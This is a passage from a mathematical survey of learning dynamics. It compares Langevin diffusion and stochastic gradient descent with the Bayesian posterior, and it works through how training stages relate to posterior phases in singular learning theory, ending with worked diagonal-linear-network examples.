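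The argument extends to posteriors with random data. Suppose samples arrive one at a time, and the diffusion uses $\nabla L_n$ after the first $n$ have arrived, with a wait after each sample for the distribution to relax. If the loss of a single sample has a bounded range, each new sample increases the relative entropy by at most that range, and a long enough wait reduces it again. The waits may have to grow exponentially with $n$, in which case $n(t)$ is again of order $\log t$.

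In the two-valley example $c^*=0.05$. The table uses a cautious schedule with $c=0.1$.

| $n$ | Time $t=e^{0.1n}$ | A's share of the Gibbs measure |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | $5\times10^{21}$ | 99.97% |
| 1,000 | $3\times10^{43}$ | 99.5% |
| 1,676 | $6\times10^{72}$ | 50% |
| 3,000 | $2\times10^{130}$ | 0.001% |

A faster schedule can satisfy the theorem while its runs still lag behind the posterior at the transition. With $c=0.06$, the schedule reaches $n=1{,}676$ at $t\approx5\times10^{43}$, about a sixth of the mean wait for one crossing, so the runs haven't had time to follow the posterior and will catch up only at larger $n$. The textbook chapter *Simulated Annealing* calls logarithmic cooling "excruciatingly slow".

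### Tracking by many runs and by one

These theorems concern the distribution over independent runs, and a single run behaves differently. With $c=0.1$ and $n$ near $1{,}676$, a run crosses between A and B about $10^{27}$ times while $n$ rises by one. As $n$ grows, the run spends more of its time in B, but it keeps going back and forth rather than leaving A for good. Gradient flow, by contrast, can't return to a phase with higher loss.

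So the posterior gives only a probability for where one run will be. If a run can't cross back over the barriers, which is closer to ordinary training, the barriers also keep the distribution from tracking the posterior. For the distribution to track it, runs must cross many times in both directions, but in the staged picture of training a run crosses only once for each transition.

The function $n(t)$ depends on the process as well as on the posterior. *An improved variant of simulated annealing that converges under fast cooling* (2019) changes the transition rates of a finite-state process but keeps its Gibbs measures, and the new process has its own constant in the logarithmic cooling schedule. Two processes can therefore pass through the same phases in the same order with different $n(t)$, much as rescaling the weights changed the speed of gradient flow without changing the posterior.

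The known convergence guarantees still use logarithmic cooling when the process has momentum. Monmarche (2015), in *Hypocoercivity in metastable settings and kinetic simulated annealing*, proves one for a Langevin process in which the weights have a velocity. For the ordinary diffusion, *Simulated annealing from continuum to discretization* (2021) shows that the probability of being more than a fixed amount above the minimum falls like a power of time. *On the Generalised Langevin Equation for Simulated Annealing* (2020) describes the trade-off in choosing $c$. A small value slows convergence to the current Gibbs measure, while a large value delays the Gibbs measure's concentration on the lowest points.

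### Motion along a set of perfect solutions

The waiting-time and annealing results are about moves between valleys. In *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, Martin Larsson asks what the diffusion does inside one connected set of perfect solutions, where it has no barrier to cross. He takes a real-analytic loss whose minimum value is zero and starts the run at a point with zero loss. The equation is

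$$dX=-n\nabla L(X)\,dt+\sqrt2\,dB,$$

which is the earlier diffusion with time sped up by a factor of $n$. (Larsson writes $\beta$ for $n$.) For large $n$, the strong drift keeps the run close to the zero set, and only motion along the set remains.

The first step is to group the points of the zero set into strata, where each stratum contains the points with the same local learning coefficient $\lambda$ and multiplicity $m$. One stratum is deeper than another if its $\lambda$ is smaller, or if the two have equal $\lambda$ and its $m$ is larger. A bounded region contains only finitely many strata.

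The second step describes the diffusion by its Dirichlet form,

$$\mathcal E_n(f,g)=\int\nabla f\cdot\nabla g\;e^{-nL}\,dx.$$

With $g=f$, this measures how fast $f$ fluctuates along the process in equilibrium. The values for all suitable $f$ and $g$ determine the process. Since the integrand contains $e^{-nL}$, the size of the integral for large $n$ depends on the same volumes as the free energy.

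Larsson then proves a limit for each stratum $Z_{\lambda,m}$ separately. The functions $f$ and $g$ must vanish near all deeper strata, and their gradients must point along the stratum. For these functions, as $n\to\infty$,

$$\frac{n^\lambda}{(\log n)^{m-1}}\,\mathcal E_n(f,g)\;\longrightarrow\;\int_{Z_{\lambda,m}}\nabla f\cdot\nabla g\;d\mu_{\lambda,m},$$

where $\mu_{\lambda,m}$ is a measure on the stratum that the proof describes explicitly. The last step shows that the limiting form belongs to a random process with continuous paths on the stratum. Within the region under study, such a path can leave only by reaching a deeper stratum. This suggests that a run descends through more and more singular strata until it reaches the deepest one accessible along the zero set.

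### A worked case: $x_1^4x_2^2$

This is the loss $x^2y^4$ from the last section with the coordinates renamed. It is zero on both axes. On the $x_1$-axis away from the origin, $\lambda$ is 1/2. On the $x_2$-axis, $\lambda$ is 1/4 both at the origin and away from it, where the loss behaves like a constant times $x_1^4$. The multiplicity is 1 everywhere. The deeper stratum is therefore the whole $x_2$-axis, and the other is the $x_1$-axis without the origin.

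Start at the point $(1,0)$. The strong drift makes $x_2$ fluctuate quickly around zero, with variance $1/(2nx_1^4)$, while $x_1$ changes slowly. The average of $nL$ over these fluctuations is $nx_1^4/(2nx_1^4)=1/2$, wherever $x_1$ is. The drift of $x_1$ is $-4nL/x_1$, so on average

$$dx_1\approx-\frac{2}{x_1}\,dt+\sqrt2\,dB.$$

The run drifts towards the origin, although the loss is zero along the $x_1$-axis. This happens because the channel of low loss around the axis has a width proportional to $1/x_1^2$, so near-optimal parameters fill more volume closer to the origin. The limiting Dirichlet form contains the same factor $1/x_1^2$ as a weight.

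Considering only motion on this axis, the pull is strong enough to trap the run at the origin. Up to a constant rescaling of time, the equation describes a Bessel process of dimension $-1$, and a Bessel process with dimension zero or less stops when it reaches zero. Before it stops, $x_1^2$ falls at an average rate of 2, so the mean time to reach zero from $x_1=1$ is 1/2. In the original time units that is $n/2$, or 838 at $n=1{,}676$. A run can therefore finish moving along a zero set long before it crosses even a low barrier.

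The run has now reached the $x_2$-axis, where the roles are reversed. The average of $nL$ over the fast motion of $x_1$ is 1/4, which gives

$$dx_2\approx-\frac{1}{2x_2}\,dt+\sqrt2\,dB.$$

This is a Bessel process of dimension 1/2. It returns to the origin repeatedly but doesn't stay there, and in the limit it never goes back to the $x_1$-axis. So the local learning coefficient falls from 1/2 to 1/4 and stays at 1/4, while the loss remains zero.

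A difference in multiplicity alone can have a similar effect. For $x_1^2x_2^2$, $\lambda=1/2$ everywhere on the axes, but $m=2$ at the origin and $m=1$ elsewhere on them. The drift becomes $-1/x_1$, and the limiting process reaches the origin with probability 1 and stays there, although its mean arrival time is infinite.

### What remains unproved, and the direction of $\lambda$

The convergence of the Dirichlet forms doesn't prove that the diffusion itself converges to the limiting processes. Larsson leaves open whether it does, and how to rigorously join the motions on different strata into one process. The example's description of a move from one axis to the other is therefore heuristic.

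The theory also covers only a narrow setting. It assumes a fixed dataset's empirical loss, which must be real-analytic, and noise of equal strength in all directions. The real-analytic condition excludes ReLU networks. The theory applies to connected sets of local minima but not to plateaus at saddles. The noise in ordinary training varies with the weights and the direction, so a result for SGD would need other methods.

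Even a complete version of this theorem would describe $\lambda$ moving in the opposite direction from the conjecture. In a sequence of posterior phases, constants aside, $\lambda$ rises as the loss falls. From A to B, for example, $\lambda$ rises from 2 to 5 while the loss drops from 0.01 to 0. On a zero set, $\lambda$ falls while the loss stays the same. Both are consistent with Watanabe's formula, because at equal loss a smaller $\lambda$ means a lower free energy.

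The theorem is therefore more relevant to stages in which complexity falls, such as the late decline of $\lambda$ in the gridworld runs. Larsson's limit provides a mechanism for such a decline under idealized noise, but it doesn't explain why a run would leave a simple solution for a more complex one with lower loss.

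## Stochastic gradient descent: noise that does not sample the posterior

Engineers rarely add Langevin noise to a training run. The noise in ordinary SGD comes from the random choice of examples, and researchers have long hoped that it has a similar effect. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (Wei, Murfet and colleagues, 2020) lists "SGD vs the posterior" among the open problems of singular learning theory, and cites earlier suggestions that small-batch SGD follows an equation whose long-run distribution is the posterior. This is roughly true near a regular minimum, under further conditions, but the noise behaves quite differently near degenerate minima.

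### Noise that depends on the weights

An SGD step with learning rate $\eta$ averages the gradients of $B$ random examples. Let $\Sigma(w)$ be the covariance matrix of the gradient of one example, so that the average has covariance $\Sigma(w)/B$. If $\eta$ is small and time is the number of steps multiplied by $\eta$, the run approximately follows

$$dw=-\nabla L\,dt+\sqrt{T\,\Sigma(w)}\;dZ,\qquad T=\frac{\eta}{B},$$

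where $Z$ is Brownian motion. Langevin diffusion has the constant matrix $(2/n)I$ in place of $T\,\Sigma(w)$.

The product model shows how much this matters. Suppose the input $x$ is a standard Gaussian and the target is $sx+\xi$, where $\xi$ is label noise (random error in the targets) with variance $\sigma^2$. An SGD step is then

$$a\to a+\eta g\,b,\qquad b\to b+\eta g\,a,$$

where $g$ is the batch average of $(s-ab)x^2+\xi x$. The covariance for one example is

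$$\Sigma=\bigl(2(s-ab)^2+\sigma^2\bigr)\begin{pmatrix}b^2&ab\\ab&a^2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The only randomness is in the number $g$, so the noise moves the weights only along $(b,a)$, the direction in which $ab$ changes fastest. At $a=b=0$ the noise vanishes, and SGD that starts there stays forever, whereas a Langevin run soon leaves. Without label noise, the noise also vanishes wherever $ab=s$, because the network then fits every example exactly. SGD settles at a point on that curve that depends on where it started.

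With label noise, the run keeps moving but doesn't explore the curve. Each step multiplies $a^2-b^2$ by exactly $1-\eta^2g^2$, so for small learning rates the difference shrinks to zero and a typical run converges to the line $a=b$. With $\eta=0.01$, $B=20$ and $\sigma=1$, the difference halves about every 139,000 steps. The posterior has a density on the plane, so it gives this line probability zero. The long-run distribution of SGD therefore can't equal a posterior in this model, for any small learning rate or sample size.

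### A Gaussian posterior near a regular minimum

The classical positive result comes from Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*. It needs a constant, small learning rate and a run that stays near one minimum, where the loss is quadratic with a positive definite curvature matrix $H$. It also treats the noise as Gaussian with a constant covariance $\Sigma$. The run then has a Gaussian long-run distribution, whose covariance $C$ solves

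$$HC+CH=T\,\Sigma.$$

The posterior for $N$ samples is also approximately Gaussian near such a minimum, with covariance $H^{-1}/N$. If $\Sigma=cI$, the solution is $C=\tfrac{Tc}{2}H^{-1}$, and the two covariances match when $N=2/(Tc)$.

The noise usually isn't isotropic, however. If the model is correct and the loss is the log-loss, a classical identity gives $\Sigma=H$ at the minimum. The solution becomes $C=\tfrac T2I$, a distribution equally wide in every direction, whereas the posterior is narrower in steep directions. In a direction with curvature $h$, SGD matches the posterior for

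$$N=\frac{2}{Th}$$

samples. With $\eta=0.01$ and $B=20$, that is 4,000 samples where $h=1$ and 40 where $h=100$. This mismatch explains the factor of two in the earlier example of fitting a normal distribution. One can reduce it by using a different learning rate in each direction, but ordinary SGD has one learning rate.

In an earlier paper, *A Variational Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms* (2016), Mandt and colleagues described how a run with a constant learning rate first moves towards an optimum and then bounces around near it. Their approximation to the posterior concerns the bouncing, but the training stages in the conjecture happen before it.

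Levine also mentions that Khan and Rue derive SGD and many other optimizers as approximations to a single Bayesian update rule. But that derivation alone doesn't show that a training run visits regions in proportion to their posterior mass.

### Noise during the stages of a deep linear network

Corlouer and colleagues studied the noise while the network is still learning features. For their equations, they assume the continuous-time model above, Gaussian inputs with uncorrelated coordinates of variance 1, and a fresh batch at every step. To separate the features, they also assume the layers stay balanced and the weights stay aligned with the target's singular directions.

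For a network with $L$ layers, let $p$ be the learned strength of a feature whose true strength is $s$. It follows a one-dimensional equation,

$$dp=\bigl[L\,p^{2-2/L}(s-p)+T\,c(p)\bigr]dt+\sqrt{D(p)}\;dZ,$$

with noise strength

$$D(p)=T L^2\bigl(2(s-p)^2+\sigma^2\bigr)\,p^{4-4/L}.$$

The correction $c(p)$ arises because $p$ is a nonlinear function of the noisy weights. The paper gives two forms of it, which differ by a factor of two in the label-noise part. For two layers, neither form is zero at $p=0$, although every example's gradient is zero there. A direct calculation for one feature and two layers instead gives $c(p)=p\,(2(s-p)^2+\sigma^2)$. The formula for $D(p)$ doesn't depend on $c(p)$.

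Without label noise, $D(p)$ is zero before the feature appears and zero again once the network has learned it. It peaks at $p=s/2$ for two layers and at $p=0.6s$ for four. With label noise, $D(p)$ still peaks before $p$ reaches $s$ if the noise is small enough, which for two layers means $\sigma$ is at most $s/2$. In simulations, the peaks predicted when the network would learn each feature.

This is almost the reverse of how Langevin noise produces a transition. In the two-valley example, a run stays at a barrier until noise of constant strength pushes it across. Here the gradient starts the transition, and the noise along a feature is strongest partway through.

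As mentioned earlier, this noise changes the timing of the stages but not their order. In Corlouer and colleagues' experiments, features appeared later than under gradient descent, and the one-feature equation suggests a reason. Near the saddle, $\log p$ grows at the average rate

$$2s-T(2s^2+\sigma^2),$$

which is below the noiseless rate of $2s$. With $T=0.1$ and no label noise, the wait becomes about 11% longer for $s=1$ and 5% longer for $s=0.5$. To reverse their order, $T$ would have to exceed $2/3$, where the continuous model is no longer reasonable.

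Even a continuous model built for SGD can get the timing badly wrong. In one experiment, SGD took about 200 units of time to learn all the features, while a simulation of the model took about 30. The model ignores the finite size of each step. The alignment assumption is also inexact, because the gradient mixes two features when both are active in an example.

Without label noise, the long-run distribution of each $p$ has a point mass at $s$, as under gradient flow. Label noise makes the distribution approximately Gaussian around $s$, with variance $\tfrac{TL}{2}\sigma^2s^{2-2/L}$. Corlouer and colleagues describe this as approximately a Boltzmann distribution, another name for a Gibbs measure, but the temperature differs between features. For two layers the variance is $T\sigma^2s$, whereas a posterior from $n$ samples with the correct noise level has variance about $\sigma^2/n$ for every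 feature. With $T=0.0005$, the two variances match at $n=2{,}000$ for $s=1$ and at $n=4{,}000$ for $s=0.5$.

### Stalling on degenerate minima

In *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD*, Corlouer and Macé compared SGD with the posterior on landscapes with one or two parameters. Their models predict $Q(w)x$ for an input $x$, where $Q$ is a polynomial, and the targets are pure noise with variance 1. The expected loss is $Q(w)^2$ up to constants. The table lists four of the landscapes, with learning coefficients calculated from the volume definition.

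| Loss | $\lambda$ at the minima | What SGD did |
|---|---|---|
| $(w+w_0)^2(w-w_0)^4$ | 1/2 at $-w_0$, 1/4 at $w_0$ | Moved from $-w_0$ to $w_0$ |
| $(w+w_0)^4(w-w_0)^6$ | 1/4 at $-w_0$, 1/6 at $w_0$ | Stayed in the basin where it started |
| $(w_1^2+w_2^2)^2\,w_1^2$ | 1/2 on the line $w_1=0$, 1/3 at the origin | Moved slowly along the line to the origin |
| $(w_1^2+w_2^2)^2\,w_1^4$ | 1/4 on the line and at the origin, where $m=2$ | Stopped on the line |

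In all four cases, the posterior eventually concentrates at the most degenerate point, which is $w_0$ in one dimension and the origin in two dimensions. SGD went to that point in two of the four cases.

Each example's gradient is a multiple of $\nabla Q$, so the noise vanishes wherever $\nabla Q=0$, even though the labels are noisy. This happens at both minima in the second row and everywhere on the line in the last row. Corlouer and Macé show more generally that, for models analytic in the weights and linear in the input, the noise covariance near a critical point is proportional to the curvature matrix. The exact conditions for such a relation are unknown for networks with nonlinear activations.

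The third landscape is a direct comparison with the last section, because near the line its loss is approximately $w_2^4w_1^2$. Take half of $Q^2$ as the loss. Minibatch noise pushes the run off the line, and the average of $w_1^2$ settles at $T/2$. Away from the line the gradient has a component towards the origin, so on average

$$\frac{dw_2}{dt}\approx-T\,w_2^3.$$

Langevin diffusion has an average drift of $-2/(nw_2)$, so it speeds up as it approaches the origin, while SGD slows down. With $\eta=0.01$ and $B=20$, SGD takes about 300,000 steps to move from $w_2=1$ to $0.5$, and about 10 million to reach $0.1$. Both processes lower $\lambda$ at constant loss, so this drift could also explain why $\lambda$ falls late in the gridworld runs.

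In the last row, the run stops before it reaches the origin, although no barrier blocks it. Langevin noise would keep it moving. This differs from the posterior's behavior, but only modestly, because the origin's only advantage is in multiplicity, and the share of the posterior away from the origin therefore falls only like $1/\log n$.

The agreement in the first row may have little to do with sampling. Corlouer and Macé used $w_0=1.8$ and a learning rate of 0.01, and almost all runs left the sharp minimum within 500 steps. Gradient descent can't settle at a minimum if the product of the learning rate and the curvature exceeds 2. Here the product is about 3.4 for the loss $Q^2$, or 1.7 for half that loss, so the steps were near or beyond that limit. This would explain why sharpness and the learning rate affected the escape rate more than the batch size or the barrier height did, even though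 barrier height matters most under the Eyring–Kramers law.

### One-way jumps in rank

Wang and Jacot (2023), in *Implicit bias of SGD in L2-regularized linear DNNs*, prove a sharper difference from Langevin diffusion without using a continuous approximation. They study linear networks with at least three layers that learn to fill in the missing entries of a matrix. The loss includes a penalty on the squared size of the weights, which creates local minima with different ranks.

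For each rank $r$, they define a set of weights that are approximately balanced, bounded and approximately of rank $r$ or less. If the penalty and the learning rate are small enough, SGD can't leave this set once it enters. For $r\ge1$, SGD also reaches the set from any starting point with probability 1, given unlimited time. It can therefore jump from a high-rank minimum to a low-rank one, but not back.

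The proof that SGD stays in the set compares how the data and the penalty affect a small singular value. In deep networks, as the singular value shrinks, the data's effect fades faster than the penalty's, so the penalty drives the value to zero. The proof for the jumps uses an unlikely sequence of draws in which SGD samples entries from only $r$ columns of the matrix for many steps. The weights for the other columns then decay.

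A Langevin sampler would cross in both directions, as it does between valleys A and B. Wang and Jacot conclude that the Langevin approximation is inadequate here. Their theorem applies even with $r=1$ and a target of higher rank, so SGD would eventually lose structure that the data support and that a posterior with enough data would keep. Training stages that add features go in the opposite direction.

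These jumps may be irrelevant on practical timescales. Wang and Jacot call the average wait potentially "absurdly large". For a $2\times2$ matrix with penalty strength 0.1 and learning rate 0.2, the proof needs a run of lucky draws lasting roughly 50 steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, and the probability of such a run is about $10^{-15}$. Yet in their experiment with those settings, a jump happened around step 2,000, so much faster routes than the one in the proof must exist. The proof also requires SGD to draw entries independently, while engineers usually shuffle the dataset and go through all of it before repeating any example.

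### A tempered posterior, if there is a steady state

*Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025) is the most direct attempt to put the learning coefficient $\lambda$ into a formula for SGD's distribution. It treats low-loss regions as a porous material through which the weights diffuse. It also uses the spectral dimension $d_s$, which measures how quickly SGD spreads through this material; the visited volume grows like $t^{d_s/2}$.

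A relation from the physics of porous media then says that the distance from the starting weights grows like $t^{d_s/(2\lambda)}$. From this they derive an effective noise strength at a chosen length scale $\xi$,

$$D_\xi=\xi^{\,2-2\lambda/d_s},$$

and, with one constant set to 1, a local steady state proportional to $e^{-L/D_\xi}$. With a flat prior, this is a tempered posterior, which means that $1/D_\xi$ replaces the number of samples in the exponent. The correction for accessibility enters through $d_s$, because SGD may be unable to reach all of the low-loss volume that the posterior counts.

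The steps have different kinds of support:

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Weights eventually move more slowly than in Brownian motion | Measured |
| A diffusion equation with memory describes this motion | Model |
| The distance grows like $t^{d_s/(2\lambda)}$ | Taken from the theory of porous media |
| The noise has equal strength in all directions | Proved only in the limit where the noise itself vanishes |
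| $D_\xi$ has the form above | Scaling argument |
| The steady state is proportional to $e^{-L/D_\xi}$ | Proved if a steady state exists and $D_\xi$ is constant in the region |

The weakest step is the claim that the noise is equal in all directions. Its proof shows that the noise matrix gets arbitrarily close to a multiple of the identity if the learning rate is small enough or the batch large enough, but this is true of any matrix that shrinks to zero. The relative differences between directions remain, and they determine the shape of the steady state. In the product model, for example, the noise has rank one at every learning rate.

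The experiments clearly support slow power-law motion. In small language models the distance grew with exponents between about 0.32 and 0.49, and in vision models with exponents below 0.005. The experiments are a weaker test of the role of $\lambda$, because Hennick and De Baerdemacker calculate $d_s$ from the measured exponent and the measured $\lambda$, so any value of $\lambda$ would fit the same curve. Their prediction that $d_s\le\lambda$ then requires only that the exponent be at most 1/2.

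They also compared SGD with a posterior. They trained 500 small networks on a two-dimensional classification task with 512 samples, grouped the solutions into clusters, and estimated each cluster's posterior share with Langevin sampling. After tempering, the two distributions over clusters agreed closely, with a relative entropy of 0.009. However, they chose $\xi$ by comparing the predicted distribution with the SGD results, and they started the Langevin samplers from SGD solutions with low loss and low $\lambda$. The comparison therefore shows that one fitted constant can make the cluster distributions agree, but it doesn't independently test SGD against the whole posterior. The fitted value, $\xi=0.5$, also makes $D_\xi$ larger where $\lambda$ is larger, whereas in the paper's interpretation of the formula, $D_\xi$ is smaller there.

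Hennick and De Baerdemacker write in the abstract of their 2026 conference version that the local steady state "(if it exists)" is effectively a tempered posterior. The condition matters because they assume an approximate steady state and acknowledge that label noise could instead drive a permanent flow through the weights. In an appendix, they show that adding a small steady drift to the slow diffusion would rule out a stationary distribution in an unbounded space. They leave the time needed to reach a steady state, if there is one, to future work.

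### What a local result can say about a sequence

The steady-state formula requires $D_\xi$, and therefore $\lambda$, to be roughly constant in the region. According to the paper, this tends to hold away from phase transitions, so the formula describes a run after it has settled in a phase. Comparing two phases with different noise strengths requires more information than the formula provides.

For example, a one-dimensional landscape might have two valleys of equal loss and shape, separated by a pass of height 0.05, with noise strength $1/1000$ on the left and $1/1200$ on the right. In the paper's diffusion equation, the steady-state density changes by a factor of $e^{-50}$ from the left valley up to the pass and by $e^{60}$ from the pass down to the right valley. The density in the right valley is therefore $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times that in the left. If the pass is twice as high,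 the factor becomes $e^{20}$. With a flat prior, the posterior divides its mass equally between the valleys in both cases. So even exact knowledge of the steady state inside each valley doesn't determine which valley SGD is more likely to occupy.

The formula does not describe plateaus at saddles either, because the run is moving away from the saddle and has no steady state to reach. It also provides no measure of progress through training. In the approximate matches with a posterior above, the effective sample size is proportional to $B/\eta$. This ratio stays constant during a run with a fixed learning rate and batch size, yet a deep linear network still learns in stages during such a run.

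If anything in SGD plays the role of sample size, $B/\eta$ is therefore a better candidate than training time. Reducing the learning rate or increasing the batch size during a run would raise this ratio, much like cooling in simulated annealing. But the run would then have to reach equilibrium between phases at each setting, which vanishing noise or one-way jumps can prevent.

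## Assumptions that would give a theorem

One model is simple enough to test the assumptions of a theorem separately: linear regression in which each coefficient is a product of two weights. The network predicts $\sum_i u_iv_ix_i$, so each input feature has its own copy of the product model, and the copies interact if the inputs are correlated. Researchers call this a diagonal linear network. Write $\beta_i=u_iv_i$ for the learned coefficients, $\beta^*$ for the true ones and $\Sigma$ for the covariance matrix of the inputs. The excess loss is

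$$L(\beta)=\tfrac12(\beta-\beta^*)^\top\Sigma\,(\beta-\beta^*).$$

A feature is active if its coefficient isn't zero.

### The path of gradient flow

Pesme and Flammarion (2023), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks*, prove what gradient flow does in this model from beginning to end, in the small-initialization limit. Each $u_i$ starts at $\sqrt2\,\alpha$ and each $v_i$ at zero, and time is in units of $\log(1/\alpha)$. Let $s_i$ be the running total of $-\partial L/\partial\beta_i$, the correlation between feature $i$ and the part of the target that the network hasn't yet fitted. Solving the flow for one feature gives

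$$|\beta_i|\approx\tfrac12\,\alpha^{\,2-2|s_i|}$$

as long as the feature is inactive. As $\alpha$ shrinks, the coefficient goes to zero if $|s_i|<1$, and it can become visible only when the total reaches 1 or −1. The theorem says that in the limit the run stays at one saddle, jumps to another, and so on, according to an algorithm:

1. At a saddle, each total changes at a constant rate.
2. The run leaves when staying longer would push some total beyond 1 or −1, or when a total that has left one of these limits reaches the other.
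3. It jumps to the point of lowest loss at which features with total 1 have coefficients of at least zero, features with total −1 have coefficients of at most zero, and all others are inactive.

The run ends at the solution with the smallest $\ell_1$ norm, which is the sum of the absolute coefficients. The data only have to be in general position, which holds with probability 1 for inputs from a continuous distribution. There can be more features than samples. Pesme and Flammarion also show that every critical point is either a global minimum or a saddle. At each saddle, the coefficients minimize the loss among all vectors with the same active features.

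### A phase for each active set

That last property suggests a way to give each plateau its own phase. The saddle is a minimum of the loss restricted to vectors with active set $S$, so it has an ordinary learning coefficient under that restriction. Pesme and Flammarion's paper doesn't contain the comparison below with a posterior.

Choose a prior that allows exact zeros. It gives every active set the same probability. Given $S$, the coefficients are Gaussian with mean zero and covariance $\sigma^2\Sigma_S^{-1}$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in the targets and $\Sigma_S$ is the covariance matrix of the active inputs. Such a prior carries as much information as one observation. After $n$ samples the inverse covariance has grown by a factor of $n+1$, and completing the square, with expected loss in place of empirical loss, gives the exact result

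$$F_n(S)-F_n(\varnothing)=\frac{|S|}{2}\log(n+1)-\frac{n^2}{n+1}\cdot\frac{L(\varnothing)-L(S)}{\sigma^2},$$

where $\varnothing$ is the empty set and $L(S)$ is the lowest loss with active set $S$. The learning coefficient is therefore half the number of active features.

The new prior gives a formula without unknown constants, which makes it possible to settle the existence and order versions of the conjecture exactly. The resulting posterior differs from that of the network with a Gaussian prior on its weights. Under the Gaussian prior, an exact zero has probability zero, and learned and absent features both have coefficient 1/2.

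A training step that lowers the loss has a posterior counterpart exactly when it increases the number of active features. If the step adds $k>0$ features to the total, the difference in free energy between the new set and the old one, as a function of the sample size $n$, starts at zero, rises, and then falls through zero once, because its derivative changes sign once. The two phases therefore swap at a single sample size, though with weak noise that size can be below one sample, where it has no meaning. If the step doesn't increase the number of active features, the new set has lower free energy at every $n>0$ and the phases never swap.

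### Uncorrelated features

Let the inputs be uncorrelated, each with variance 1. The correlation of an inactive feature with the unfitted part of the target is then $\beta^*_i$, whatever else the network has learned. Its total reaches 1 or −1 at

$$t_i=\frac1{|\beta^*_i|},$$

and its coefficient jumps to $\beta_i^*$. Features with larger coefficients come first, and no feature becomes inactive again.

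In the posterior, the free energy is a sum over features. Adding feature $i$ changes it by

$$\tfrac12\log(n+1)-\frac{n^2}{n+1}\cdot\frac{(\beta^*_i)^2}{2\sigma^2},$$

which is lower for larger $|\beta^*_i|$ at every $n$ and changes sign once. The leading phase at $n$ therefore consists of all features whose critical sample size is below $n$, and it too gains features in order of $|\beta^*_i|$. The existence and order versions both hold. (If two coefficients have the same absolute value, the two features enter together in both sequences.)

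This is a theorem, though a small one, about the expected loss. In a real dataset, the log-likelihood gain from a feature near its critical size has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{\log n}$, or 2.5 at $n=650$, so features with similar coefficients can enter the posterior in either order.

Timing is more complicated. To a good approximation, the critical sizes satisfy

$$\frac{n_i}{\log n_i}=\frac{\sigma^2}{(\beta_i^*)^2}=\sigma^2t_i^2.$$

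With $\sigma^2=100$, coefficients of 1 and 0.5 appear in training at times 1 and 2, and in the posterior at about 650 and 3,230 samples. Sample size is far from proportional to training time, so the rule that counts the examples SGD has used fails. But for a known noise level, one increasing function converts every $t_i$ into $n_i$, whatever the true coefficients are. This function depends on $\sigma^2$, which has no effect on gradient flow on the expected loss. Raising the noise variance from 100 to 400 moves the first feature's critical size from about 650 to 3,230 but leaves the training run unchanged. A timing theorem that covers both problems would need the noise level as an input, along with the starting scale, which is absorbed into the unit of time.

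### A correlated feature

We now add a third input that has no effect on the target. All three inputs have variance 1. The first two are uncorrelated, and the third has correlation 0.6 with each of them. The true coefficients are $(1,\,0.9,\,0)$ and the noise variance is 100.

The target's correlations with the three inputs are 1, 0.9 and $0.6\times1.9=1.14$. The useless third feature has the largest correlation because it is correlated with both of the others. Its total reaches 1 first, at $t=1/1.14\approx0.877$, and its coefficient jumps to 1.14. The first two features then have remaining correlations of 0.316 and 0.216, and the first feature's total reaches 1 at $t\approx1.266$. The run then jumps to the best fit with features 1 and 3, whose coefficients are 0.494 and 0.844.

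Feature 2's total reaches 1 at $t\approx1.587$. All three coefficients can now be positive, but the loss in that region is lowest at the true solution, where the third coefficient is zero. The run therefore jumps to that solution, adding feature 2 and dropping feature 3 in the same step.

| Active features | Excess loss | $\lambda$ | Visited by gradient flow | Leads the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
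| None | 0.905 | 0 | Until $t=0.877$ | Until $n\approx474$ |
| 3 | 0.255 | 1/2 | $0.877$ to $1.266$ | 474 to 1,422 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.177 | 1 | $1.266$ to $1.587$ | Never |
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 1 | After $t=1.587$ | From $n\approx1{,}422$ |

The critical sizes are calculated from the loss and $\lambda\log n$ terms alone, and using the exact formula changes each by less than two samples. The posterior goes straight from feature 3 to features 1 and 2, so the order version fails. The existence version also fails, because the last training step replaces one feature with another, which lowers the loss while $\lambda$ stays at 1, and the pair $\{1,2\}$ has more posterior mass than $\{1,3\}$ at every $n>0$.

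The step from $\{3\}$ to $\{1,3\}$ does have a counterpart in the pairwise sense of Chen and colleagues' antecedent hypothesis. Those two phases swap order in posterior weight at about 5,520 samples, long after $\{1,2\}$ has become the dominant phase.

In Pesme and Flammarion's own two-feature illustration, one feature also replaces the other, as the coefficients go from $(0.2,\,0)$ to $(0,\,1.6)$ before reaching the solution. The inputs there have unequal variances, but the three-feature example rules out the units of measurement as the explanation.

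With equal coefficients, the failure of existence is sensitive to constants. If the prior makes the active coefficients independent, each with variance 100, the region of good fits for the correlated pair $\{1,3\}$ has a volume up to 1.25 times that for $\{1,2\}$, which lowers its free energy by about 0.22. This puts $\{1,3\}$ ahead of $\{1,2\}$ below about 126 samples, where each pair has about 2% as much mass as the empty set. This swap satisfies the definition of existence, but it has little to do with why the run moved. The failure of order doesn't depend on this swap, since $\{1,3\}$ still never leads overall.

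### A linear clock for a time average

The example looks quite different under the network's own Gaussian prior, if one follows the most probable weights instead of the posterior mass. Berthier (2025), in *Diagonal Linear Networks and the Lasso Regularization Path*, proves the closest existing result. The lasso is a standard method for sparse regression that minimizes

$$L(\beta)+\frac1\mu\|\beta\|_1$$

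and sets many coefficients to zero. Berthier considers the average of the coefficients over the run so far, again in the small-initialization limit. If $\mu$ times the lasso solution moves in one direction in every coordinate as $\mu$ grows, the average at rescaled time $t$ minimizes the lasso objective with $\mu=t$.

It takes one more step to bring in the sample size. With a Gaussian prior of standard deviation $w$ on each weight, the most probable weights after $n$ samples minimize

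$$\frac{n}{\sigma^2}L(u\odot v)+\frac{\|u\|^2+\|v\|^2}{2w^2},$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. As in the one-feature case, balanced weights reduce the second term to $\|\beta\|_1/w^2$. The most probable network is therefore the lasso solution with $\mu=nw^2/\sigma^2$. Combined with Berthier's theorem, this gives

$$n=\frac{\sigma^2}{w^2}\,t.$$

Here training time corresponds to sample size in direct proportion. Solving for the lasso path shows that Berthier's condition holds in the three-feature example. With $w=1$, feature 3 enters the most probable network at about 88 samples, feature 1 at 127 and feature 2 at 159. These sample sizes are exactly 100 times the jump times of the run. The coefficient of feature 3 then shrinks like $71/n$ but never reaches zero.

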